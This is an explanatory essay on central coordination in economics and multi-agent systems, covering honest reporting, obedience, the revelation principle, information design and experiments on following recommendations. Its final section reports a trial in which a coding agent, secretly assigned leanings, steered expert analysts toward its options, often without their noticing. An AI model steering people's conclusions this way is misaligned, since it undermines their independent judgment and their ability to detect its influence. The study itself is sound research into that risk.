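# Why central coordination struggles when people distrust its recommendations or hold private information

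## What a central coordinator needs from the people it coordinates

In central coordination, one body gathers information from many people or organisations, works out a joint plan and tells each of them what to do. The body may be a public office, a company or a computer program. Examples include airports that share out landing slots, organ exchanges and some electricity networks. Economists study such arrangements in mechanism design, and computer scientists study them in research on multi-agent systems, where many people and programs with different aims have to reach joint decisions.

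A central coordinator that can see everyone's needs can find plans that people acting separately would miss. But it relies on those people to give it the facts and then to carry out the plan.

### Reports, computation, recommendations

Call the central body the coordinator, and the people or organisations it deals with the participants. Coordination then takes three steps.

1. Each participant reports something about its wants, costs or circumstances. This is its private information, which the coordinator cannot observe.
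2. The coordinator applies a rule to the reports and computes a plan. The rule is the mechanism: it turns reports into recommendations, allocations and, in some cases, payments.
3. The coordinator recommends an action to each participant, who remains free to do something else.

Slanted reports spoil the plan at step 1, before any computing begins, and disobedience spoils it after step 3. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the standard names for these problems. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share information honestly, and moral hazard is the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires when nobody can easily monitor them.

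A small example shows both. One street's power supply can charge two electric cars tonight, and three households want a charge. Household A values it at £10, B at £6 and C at £4. The best plan charges A and B. Ignoring the price of electricity, the plan's surplus (the total value participants get from an outcome, minus what it costs them) is £16. Charging A and C would yield £14, and charging B and C £10.

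The coordinator does not know these values and has to ask. If charging is free and the two highest reports win, C can win by claiming £7. The coordinator then charges A and C instead of A and B. C gains £4 and B loses £6, so total surplus falls by £2 without any error in the software.

Suppose instead that all three households tell the truth, the coordinator asks C to wait, and C plugs in anyway. If the supply splits evenly among the three cars, and two thirds of a charge is worth two thirds of the full value, the surplus drops to £13.33. C gains £2.67 by ignoring the recommendation. A household might also plug in early to be safe because it doubts the schedule.

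### From Hayek to Myerson

These questions came into economics through an argument about socialism. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) recall in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* that the dispute was largely about whether a centralised system could uncover information scattered among many people and use it efficiently. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that it could not. He had in mind "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the knowledge a shipper uses to make a living filling half-empty steamers. Statistics lose such knowledge because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin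 becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why tin is scarce.

Hayek's objection concerns whether knowledge can reach the centre, while the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked whether people would report it honestly. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz described a mechanism in 1960 as a system of messages with a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every set of messages. Early work on mechanisms mostly measured how much communication and computation they required, and left out incentives. Hurwicz added incentives in 1972 with the idea of incentive compatibility. Ledyard explains in *Incentive Compatibility* (1989) that a process has this property if participants would see no advantage in breaking its rules.

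Hurwicz also proved a limit for standard exchange economies, in which people trade goods they own. If a mechanism there makes honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do, and leaves nobody worse off for taking part, it will sometimes fail to achieve all the possible gains from trade.

Several economists worked out the theory of honest reporting during the 1970s. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) then combined honesty and obedience in a single model. Its coordinator is like the owner of a corporation who questions managers and employees and sends them instructions, but cannot see what they know or fully control what they do.

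Computer scientists have since taken up the argument. In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) observe that large AI systems may need people's electricity demand, travel preferences or health data to share out limited resources, which raises privacy concerns and gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. They criticise earlier research on multi-agent systems for treating the citizen as a passive source of data or a simple rational decision maker. They propose a personal agent for each participant, which is software that knows that person's preferences and deals with others on their behalf. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial, though it lists car charging among the possible uses. Myerson started from a trustworthy coordinator, and the paper's main addition to that older theory is the claim that the benefits will arrive only if citizens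 trust the system.

### Honesty and obedience as one condition

Under Myerson's condition, each participant must do at least as well by reporting honestly and following the recommendation as by making any false report and departing in any way from the recommendation that follows. The condition assumes that everyone else is honest and obedient.

In symbols, let *t* be a participant's true private information and *r* its report. Let δ be its plan for turning a recommendation into an action, with "obey" as the plan of doing exactly what the coordinator recommends. Write U(r, δ | t) for the payoff the participant expects. The condition, which Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, set out in full, is then

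U(t, obey | t) ≥ U(r, δ | t), for every participant and every t, r and δ.

The expected payoff is an average over what the participant does not know:

U(r, δ | t) = Σ p(s | t) · π(d, e | r, s) · u(δ(d), e; t, s).

Here *s* is the other participants' information, and p(s | t) is the probability the participant assigns to *s*. The mechanism, π, is the probability that the coordinator recommends *d* to this participant and *e* to the others after receiving the reports *r* and *s*. The last term, *u*, is the participant's payoff from the resulting actions. The sum runs over all values of *s*, *d* and *e*.

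This condition includes two narrower ones. The honesty constraint requires that a participant who always obeys cannot gain by misreporting, and the obedience constraint requires that a participant who always reports truthfully cannot gain by departing from the recommendation. A mechanism can satisfy both and still fail the broader condition, so checking them separately is not enough.

To see how, give the street's coordinator a different task, that of moving some charging to the night. Some households are flexible and value a charge at £6 at any hour. Others need the car in the evening, so that a charge at seven o'clock is worth £6 to them and a charge after midnight only £1. The coordinator cannot tell which household is which, and cannot see when a car charges. It takes £3 off the bill of any household that reports being flexible and recommends that it charge after midnight. It recommends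 seven o'clock to the rest. A household that needs its car in the evening faces these payoffs:

| Report | Charges at the recommended hour | Charges at the other hour |
|---|---|---|
| "Not flexible" (true) | £6 | £1 |
| "Flexible" (false) | £1 + £3 = £4 | £6 + £3 = £9 |

This household gets £6 if it tells the truth and obeys, £4 if it lies and then obeys, and £1 if it tells the truth and then disobeys. It therefore passes both separate tests, as do the flexible households. But it can get £9 by claiming to be flexible, taking the discount and plugging in at seven. The honesty constraint alone would permit any discount up to £5, while the joint condition permits none. If the coordinator has a meter that records the hour of charging, however, it can pay only for charging that happens at night.

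Economists call it a double deviation when someone lies about private information and then also disobeys the coordinator's recommendation. *Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) studies this in employment, where a worker can choose a contract meant for someone of different productivity and then also choose a different level of effort. It shows that a contract must deter lying alone and disobedience alone, but that this is in general not enough to deter the two together. To cover every case, the paper specifies an action for each pair of true and reported types, including what a worker would best do after a lie. In some of its examples, the best contract pays a bonus for reaching a set output target. Any slackening then shows up in the output, so the employer has to give up money only because of the worker's private information.

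Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2023), in *Data Monetization through Strategic Coordination of Privately Informed Agents*, find the same difficulty in pricing platforms, citing the rental-pricing service RealPage and Amazon's tools for sellers as examples. The platform in their model knows market demand, asks each firm for private facts such as its costs, and sells each a recommended action. A firm may misstate its costs and then also ignore the recommendation. For a platform that wants the firms as a group to do well, obedience is harder to secure than honesty. Suitable fees can always secure honest reports without distorting the recommendations, but the platform has to give up the plan it would otherwise choose because firms must be willing to follow it. The result depends on a particular mathematical form for payoffs and uncertainty, and what is good for the firms may be bad for their customers.

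The joint condition is a long list of inequalities, but it is manageable because each one is linear in the probabilities in π. When the lists of types and actions are finite, finding the coordinator's best mechanism is therefore a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives this programme for a single participant, assuming that after any lie the participant takes whichever action suits them best.

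### The revelation principle

Under the revelation principle, a mechanism in which participants report honestly and obey recommendations can reproduce any outcome that rational participants would reach in equilibrium under any other scheme. In equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A coordinator therefore cannot escape the condition by using a cleverer process, such as an auction or several rounds of bargaining.

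The proof in Myerson's lecture works by simulation.

1. Take any scheme in equilibrium, and note what each participant reports given its true information and what it does on receiving each message. Some of the reports may be lies, and some of the actions may be disobedient.
2. A new coordinator asks each participant in confidence for its true information.
3. The coordinator works out which reports, lies included, the participants would have sent under the old scheme, and feeds them into the old rule.
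4. It works out what each participant would then have done, disobedience included, and recommends exactly that.
5. Suppose that somebody could gain by lying to the new coordinator or by ignoring its recommendation. The same person could have gained by making the corresponding change under the old scheme. But the old scheme was in equilibrium, so no such gain exists.

Suppose the households on the street habitually claim twice their true value, and those told to charge at midnight plug in at eleven. The new coordinator asks for true values, doubles them, applies the old rule to the results, and recommends eleven o'clock wherever that rule would have produced midnight. Households have nothing to gain from exaggerating, since the coordinator already does it for them.

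The revelation principle is a point in favour of central coordination, because it shows that a coordinator could in theory achieve whatever a market or a negotiation achieves in equilibrium. It also spares researchers from searching through every possible institution, since they need only compare mechanisms in which people report their information honestly and follow the coordinator's recommendations.

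But it does not make the best plan attainable, because the simulation copies the old scheme's losses along with its successes. On the street, if charging is free, a coordinator who must ask people for their values cannot achieve the £16 plan, because C would gain by exaggerating. Payments can change that, but getting honest answers often requires giving something else up.

Myerson works out the price in a sale between two people. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each party knows only its own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. If a coordinator always recommends a price halfway between the reported values, the $0 seller expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80. Consider instead the plan that allows the most trade while treating both sides alike and giving neither a reason to lie. If the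 seller reports $0 and the buyer $100, they trade at $50. If the reports are $80 and $100, or $0 and $20, they trade with probability 5/6, at $80 or $20 respectively. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether it lies or not. The risk of losing a sale keeps the reports honest, but it also leaves a 1 in 12 chance that a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a mechanism may have worse equilibria besides the honest one, and participants may end up in one of those. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that the revelation principle can fail when several participants, with both private information and free choices of action, interact over several stages and must behave rationally even after unexpected events. The coordinator may then need to send more than recommendations. In one of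 their examples, it must be able to promise a participant that it will almost certainly disregard that participant's later report.

### A trustworthy coordinator with private channels

The proof also assumes that each participant communicates separately and confidentially with a trustworthy coordinator, and it depends heavily on this assumption.

Confidentiality matters because a participant who sees another's report may gain a reason to lie. In the sale above, suppose the $0 seller learns that the buyer has reported $100. The seller now earns a certain $50 by reporting honestly, but claiming $80 earns $80 with probability 5/6, or $66.67 on average. The seller therefore does better by lying, although the same plan gave the seller no reason to lie when reports were sealed.

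Recommendations may also need to be kept private. In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson adapts a game in which players have no private information, so the only issue is whether they will follow the recommendations. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes down | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

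Both players would like the down-left outcome, which gives them 4 each, but either would deviate from it to get 5. With a public coin toss, they can alternate between up-left and down-right and average 3 each. A coordinator can raise this to 3.33 by picking up-left, down-left or down-right with equal probability and telling each player only its own part. If player 1 is told "down", player 2 is equally likely to play left or right, so both of player 1's actions yield 2.5 on average and it has no reason to disobey. If the coordinator announced the chosen outcome to both players, player 1 would switch to "up" whenever it was down-left, and the scheme would collapse. The coordinator's success depends partly on keeping each player's instruction private, which is a problem if it hopes to win trust by publishing everything.

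A trustworthy coordinator also keeps to the announced rule after the reports come in. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume a coordinator who is indifferent among outcomes and can therefore commit to any rule. Few real coordinators fit that description. If household A honestly reports a value of £10 and the coordinator then invents a fee of £9.99, A's own report has made that fee possible. Under the older, less honest scheme, A could have kept its true value private, so the two schemes are equivalent only while the rule stays fixed.

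Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that two mechanisms can produce the same outcome even though one requires participants to reveal their complete preferences and the other only the trades they wish to make at the going price. Participants may prefer to reveal less because they fear that somebody will later use the information against them, or simply because they value their privacy.

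## Why people disregard a recommendation

A coordinator that can only recommend depends on people choosing to do what it proposes. Suppose that a navigation service recommends a particular road to a driver. The driver may ignore it for any of five reasons:

- **Competence.** The service has misjudged traffic before, and the driver expects it to do so again.
- **Interest.** The driver suspects that a shopping centre on that road pays the service for passing trade.
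- **Other people's compliance.** The road will be clear only if other drivers go where the service sends them, and this driver expects them not to.
- **Missing knowledge.** The driver knows that a school on that road finishes at three o'clock, and the service does not.
- **Sacrifice.** The road is slower for this driver, and the service recommends it to relieve congestion for everyone else.

Even in the laboratory, it is hard to tell why someone has rejected a recommendation, according to *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024). The person may have misunderstood the probabilities or thought the other player irrational. The reason matters because an explanation can overcome some refusals but not others.

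### What an explanation can cure

Explaining a recommendation helps most when a driver doubts the service's competence, if the driver can check the explanation. A driver told that an accident has closed a lane can look for the accident, and a service that is right about such things builds a record of accuracy.

The remedy is different when the service lacks information the driver has. If the service gives its reasons, the driver can see whether it has allowed for the school. If it has not, the driver may be right to refuse and needs a way to tell the service about the school.

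Doubts about whose interests the coordinator serves are harder to settle, because the coordinator chooses what to explain. The same data can lead to very different advice depending on the answer. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2026) shows this for pricing platforms of the kind the same researchers studied in 2023. A platform that serves the firms makes their prices move together as closely as it can, while one that serves the firms' customers tells the firms nothing about overall demand or about each other. A firm cannot tell from a recommended price alone whom the platform serves.

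In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues model a broker who wants to earn as much as possible from a sale. The seller knows the item's quality, better items cost more to produce, and either side can refuse to trade at the end. The paper proves that the broker cannot give informative advice and also get both sides to report honestly and follow it. The seller will report honestly and follow the advice only if the payment does not vary with the seller's report. Informative advice then requires the buyer's payment to be constant too, but a constant payment cannot get the buyer to both report honestly and follow the advice. The broker can therefore only recommend trade always or never, so the buyer learns nothing about quality from the recommendation. Informative advice becomes possible if all qualities cost the same to produce.

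People who doubt that others will comply need to know that the others have heard and accepted the plan, so explaining it to each person separately is not enough. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) lists public announcement of the coordinator's rule among the factors associated with high compliance in earlier experiments.

Explaining a recommendation that requires a sacrifice may make people less likely to follow it. Telling drivers that they are being sent on a slower road to shorten other people's journeys might persuade those who care about others, but it also confirms to everyone else that the other road is quicker.

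### Two firms and a loading bay

A plan can fail when participants doubt that others will follow it, even if everyone trusts the coordinator. The standard tool for studying such plans is correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A coordinator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each participant its own part. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if no participant can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

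This is the obedience constraint for a case in which nobody has private information to report. With π for the probabilities of the recommendations and *u* for a participant's payoff, as before, it reads

Σ π(d, e) · u(d, e) ≥ Σ π(d, e) · u(d′, e), for every participant, every recommendation *d* and every alternative *d′*,

where both sums run over the others' actions *e*.

Suppose two firms share a loading bay. Every morning, each firm either yields or goes first. The payoffs below come from an example in Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Each cell lists firm 1's payoff, then firm 2's.

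| | Firm 2 yields | Firm 2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Firm 1 goes first | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both firms yield, each earns 6, but a firm that expects the other to yield prefers to go first and earn 7. Without a coordinator, one equilibrium has firm 1 always going first, and another has firm 2 always going first. In a third, each firm independently tries to go first with probability one-third. They then earn an average of 4.67 each and block each other one morning in nine.

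A coordinator can improve on this by randomly choosing one of the three outcomes other than "both go", with equal probability, and telling each firm only its own part. We assume for now that the other firm obeys.

- A firm that hears "go" knows that the other has heard "yield". It earns 7 by going and 6 by yielding, so it goes.
- A firm that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "go". Yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so it yields.

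Obeying is therefore best in both cases, and each firm averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

Now let firm 1 suspect that firm 2 ignores "yield" with probability *q*. When firm 1 hears "go", it expects

- 7(1 − q) from going, and
- 6(1 − q) + 2q = 6 − 4q from yielding.

If firm 1 goes, it gains 1 if firm 2 obeys and loses 2 if firm 2 disobeys, so yielding is better once *q*, the probability that firm 2 disobeys, exceeds one third.

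Suppose firm 1's suspicion is above that level but mistaken, because firm 2 has always obeyed. Firm 1 now yields every morning, whatever the coordinator recommends. Its average falls to 4.67, while firm 2's rises to 6.33. Eventually firm 2 notices that the bay is always free and starts going first every day. Firm 1 then earns 2 and firm 2 earns 7, for a total of 9 instead of 10. Firm 2 now ignores "yield", as firm 1 had feared, but only because firm 1 distrusted it.

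Firm 1 needed evidence about firm 2, such as a record of firm 2's past compliance. Explaining the coordinator's method more fully would not have helped, because neither firm doubted the coordinator's skill or motives.

Aumann also proved that rational people will behave as in a correlated equilibrium even without a coordinator, if everyone knows that they are all rational and they start from the same probabilities. The two firms do not start from the same probabilities, since they disagree about how firm 2 will behave even though they have the same information. The theory allowed for such disagreement from the start. Forges and Ray recall that the 1974 paper was mainly about people who base their choices on events whose odds they may dispute, such as horse races and elections.

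### Two roads and a sacrifice

Obeying the loading-bay plan was in each firm's own interest as long as it trusted the other. Under some good plans, obeying is not in everyone's interest even when they trust each other. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Two roads connect a suburb to a station. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes an hour if all the drivers use it and proportionally less if fewer do, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it.

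Left to themselves, all the drivers take the short road, because it is never slower than the long one and is quicker whenever anybody stays off it. Everyone then spends 60 minutes. If a share *x* takes the short road instead, the average journey in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, so the best plan cuts it from 60 minutes to 45. Half the drivers spend 30 minutes on the road and the other half spend 60.

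Drivers whom the plan sends to the long road are no worse off than they were under free choice, but each could save about 30 minutes by switching to the short road, since one extra car barely slows it. The short road slows down as more drivers switch, but it remains quicker until everybody is on it and the plan's whole benefit is gone. The plan collapses even if all the drivers understand it and agree that it is the best one.

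Taking turns would make the plan fairer, since each driver would average 45 minutes over time. Drivers would still be tempted to switch roads on the days they were assigned the long one.

The coordinator might instead ask people to commit before they know which role they will get. Forges and Ray describe a game in which this works. Its two players earn 3 each in the only equilibrium, but a lottery over outcomes would give them 4 each on average. Once the players know the lottery's result, one may prefer to break the agreement. But if both must decide beforehand whether to be bound by it, each does best to accept as long as the other accepts.

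Binding agreements also fail on Pigou's roads if drivers can choose whether to sign. When everyone else signs, a driver who stays out can take the short road every day in 30 minutes, instead of averaging 45 under the plan. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to make the agreement compulsory, start it only if everybody signed, or charge for using the short road.

### How withholding information can secure obedience

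Everyone on Pigou's roads knows the travel times. A coordinator that knows something the drivers do not can also influence them by choosing what to tell them, which economists study as information design. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a designer who cannot force people to act or change the payoffs of their actions. The designer can only commit in advance to a rule for what to tell them. Participants know the rule and follow a recommendation if it is their best choice given what the recommendation implies. The designer often does best by concealing part of what it knows.

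A change to Pigou's example shows why. Suppose the long road takes 60 minutes on bad days and 20 on good days. The two kinds of day are equally common, and only the coordinator knows which kind it is. The short road works as before.

If the coordinator announces the truth, everyone takes the short road on bad days and spends 60 minutes. On good days a third of the drivers use it and both roads take 20 minutes, so the average is 40. If the coordinator says nothing, drivers expect the long road to take 40 minutes. Two thirds of them choose the short road, which then also takes 40, so the average is still 40.

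Now let the coordinator send each driver a private recommendation, choosing at random who gets which road:

| | Bad day | Good day |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers sent to the short road | 80% | 40% |
| Time on the short road | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time on the long road | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average journey | 50.4 minutes | 21.6 minutes |

The average travel time over both kinds of day is 36 minutes. Drivers will obey because they cannot expect to save time by switching roads. The coordinator sends 60% of drivers to the long road on good days and 20% on bad days, so for a driver sent there, the chance that the day is good is three in four. The long road then takes 30 minutes on average (¾ × 20 + ¼ × 60), and so does the short road (¾ × 24 + ¼ × 48). A driver sent to the short road expects 40 minutes there and about 47 on the long road.

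The plan works because on bad days a fifth of the drivers take a road that is 12 minutes slower than the other. They would refuse if they knew the day was bad, but under the plan every driver saves four minutes a day on average. The coordinator can publish the rule and needs to hide only the day's conditions. Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025) study the general problem in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* and show that, when road conditions are uncertain, informing drivers in suitable ways can ease congestion and make them better off overall.

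The recommendations must also be private, because a driver who saw everyone else's recommendations could work out the day's conditions. According to Bergemann and Morris, private messages suit a designer who wants people to do different things, while a public message is better when their actions should match exactly.

Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, reach a similar conclusion about waiting lines. Under mild conditions, the best design is to serve people in order of arrival and tell them only whether to join and whether to stay. Someone who learned that the line ahead was long might give up, but someone who has only the coordinator's recommendation to stay must judge by the average wait.

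Withholding information can also serve the coordinator at the participant's expense. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives the example of a regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gains 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, while one who withdraws gets 0. With no information the depositor always withdraws, and with full information the depositor withdraws half the time. The regulator's best rule is to recommend staying whenever the bank is solvent and in 90% of the cases when it is insolvent. The depositor is then just willing to obey, and the probability of withdrawal falls to 5%.

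Under this rule, 47% of the recommendations to stay come when the bank is insolvent. The depositor earns nothing on average, compared with 0.45 under full disclosure. On the roads, by contrast, secrecy benefits the drivers themselves.

In the bank example, the regulator also has less influence when the depositor has private information. If the depositor has an independent tip that is right 70% of the time, the regulator can no longer limit withdrawals to 10% of insolvencies and has to accept at least 43%. If the tip is right 82.5% of the time, the minimum rises to 67%. These figures assume that the regulator knows what the tip was. If it has to ask the depositor, its influence shrinks further.

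### What secrecy costs over repeated use

These calculations concern a single encounter with a coordinator that keeps to its announced rule, an assumption that Bergemann and Morris concede "may be problematic in many settings". Over repeated use, people compare recommendations with results. One time in four, a driver sent to the long road spends an hour on it, and may hear later that a neighbour took 48 minutes on the other. A driver who knows and accepts the rule can tolerate this for the sake of a shorter average journey, but other drivers will probably suspect incompetence or a hidden interest. The coordinator cannot answer their suspicion on the day without revealing the information it needs to hide.

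Even slight doubt can also lead drivers to disregard the plan, because a driver sent to the long road is exactly indifferent between obeying and switching. Suppose a few bad experiences lead the driver to put the chance of a bad day at 30% instead of 25%. The long road now seems to take 32 minutes and the short road 31.2, so the driver switches. A coordinator can make the plan less sensitive to such doubts by sending fewer people to the long road on bad days, but the plan then saves less time.

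Openness can work better over time than it does at first. In the laboratory experiment *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information about congestion was counterproductive in the short run. But as people adjusted their behaviour, informing some or all of them led to better results than informing nobody. A coordinator that judged openness by its early results could therefore choose secrecy too soon.

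Distrust can also distort the information that later recommendations depend on. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) models a user and an online platform that respond to each other over many rounds. Under its definition, users trust a platform if their best long-run strategy is to do what suits them at each moment. Users without that trust adjust their behaviour to influence what the platform will infer. For example, someone may enjoy a song on Spotify but not "like" it, to avoid getting more songs by the same artist.

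One of the paper's examples is a simplified model of a user who wants to keep a personal trait secret and therefore skips anything that might reveal it. This gives the platform a false picture of the user's tastes and makes all of its recommendations worse. If the platform shows only items unrelated to the trait, it can no longer learn about the trait, but the user can safely behave naturally again. In the model, both end up better off than when the platform tried to learn everything.

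## When people follow recommendations and when they do not

In theory, people follow a recommendation if doing so benefits them and they expect others to follow theirs too. Laboratory experiments test this prediction directly, usually with students and small sums of money. Evidence from workplaces, homes and school districts is messier, but it covers reasons for refusing that the experiments leave out, such as knowing something the coordinator doesn't.

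### Recommended play in the laboratory

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people follow bad recommendations as readily as good ones. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played a game with the same structure as the loading bay. If both players yield, each earns 7 points. If only one goes first, that player earns 9 and the other 3. If both go first, neither earns anything. In the symmetric equilibrium without a coordinator, each player goes first 40% of the time and earns 5.4 points on average.

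Each subject played 40 rounds against changing partners. In 20 of those rounds a computer drew a pair of actions at random and privately recommended one to each player. Everyone knew the probabilities, and a quiz checked that they understood they were free to ignore the advice. The instructions never urged anyone to follow it or suggested that following it might pay. Each session used one of four plans:

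| Plan | What the computer recommends | Average payoff if everyone obeys | Recommendations followed | Rate expected if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | One player goes first (2/3 of rounds) or both yield (1/3) | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin toss | Exactly one player goes first | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | One player goes first (80%) or both do (20%) | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | Both yield (80%) or one goes first (20%) | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

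The "very good" plan pays the most but violates the obedience constraint. A player told to yield knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other player was also told to yield. Yielding then earns 6.56 on average, while going first earns 8. Players who yield therefore give up earnings, and they became less willing to do so over time. In the last five rounds, they followed only 51% of the plan's recommendations. This suggests that subjects were not simply trying to please the experimenters, or they would have followed this plan as well.

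The "bad" plan satisfies the obedience constraint, because a player who expects the other to obey does best by obeying too. Players still gave it little weight. If everyone had obeyed it, they would have done worse than they could expect to do without a coordinator. A coordinator therefore seems to need a plan that satisfies the obedience constraint and also leaves people better off than they would be on their own.

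Even the good plan lost most of its value. Individuals followed 73% of its recommendations, so both members of a pair did so only 53% of the time. The plan was predicted to earn players almost a full point more than having no coordinator, but they averaged 5.44 points, only 0.05 more than the 5.39 in rounds without recommendations across all the sessions. The coin-toss plan had a lower predicted payoff, but players averaged 5.65 points under it. The differences in average earnings between the four plans were not statistically significant, so the experiment cannot establish that simpler plans do better. But it does show that most of a plan's predicted gain can disappear when people ignore about a quarter of its recommendations.

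Subjects who followed the good and coin-toss plans more often also tended to make better choices given what their partners did, so some of the refusals were mistakes. Success with earlier recommendations made people somewhat more likely to follow the next one, but it explained little of the variation in their behaviour.

Cason and Sharma (2007) had already studied why people refuse advice that would have earned them more. They used a similar game, in which a plan was worth 31.1 points to each player and an equilibrium was worth 20.4. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed roughly 80% of recommendations and earned well above the equilibrium payoff, though less than the plan's. Cason and Sharma considered two explanations for the refusals. Players might have doubted that their partner would obey, or they might have cared about the partner's earnings, for instance by resenting a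 plan that sometimes gave them 9 points and the partner 48.

Cason and Sharma tested whether subjects refused recommendations because they doubted the other player would follow theirs or because they cared about that player's payoff. When a computer program that always followed its recommendations replaced the partner, subjects complied more often. In a control version, another person received the program's earnings, so envy and generosity could affect choices as much as before, and the recommendations still worked. The refusals therefore came from doubt about the other player, which was also the problem for the two firms at the loading bay.

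In both experiments the coordinator had no interest of its own, made no errors and knew everything relevant about the game. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people behave when they suspect the coordinator's motives or know something it does not.

### Advice from an algorithm

People can also distrust advice because it comes from a program. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the model's.

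*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so apparently they wanted some control but did not need much.

Logg, Minson and Moore reached a contrary result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their subjects made an estimate, received advice and then could revise their estimate. They followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

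The two results are compatible, since participants in the aversion experiments saw the algorithm make errors and those in the appreciation experiments mostly did not. This is a problem for a coordinating program in daily use, because people may start with more faith in it than in a human planner and lose that faith quickly once they see it fail.

In all of these experiments, the advice was a number. AI agents can now work alongside a person, argue for a choice and answer objections, and the evidence suggests that people follow such agents too readily.

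### Fifty analysts and an AI agent

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of how far experts defer to an AI agent. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

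The task contained four analytical decisions on which competent people could differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost;
- whether to compare levels, with adjustments, or changes over time;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled;
- whether to weight farms equally or by production.

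For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

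The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices largely determined the final recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned leanings alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who steers the steps of an analysis can therefore steer its conclusion without arguing for it.

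Most of the analysts did not report this influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar, older study in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the estate agents largely denied it.

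How the agent worked with the analysts helps explain the result. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. It rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and analysts seldom asked. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Turner proposes instructing agents to point out such choices and explain why an analyst might decide differently.

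The trial has limits that affect how to interpret the 86%. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Almost a third of them had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had begun. The agent was also instructed to take a side, though agents without such instructions are not neutral either. In a separate check, one picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts in different organisations who used such an agent could all lean the same way while believing that they had judged independently.

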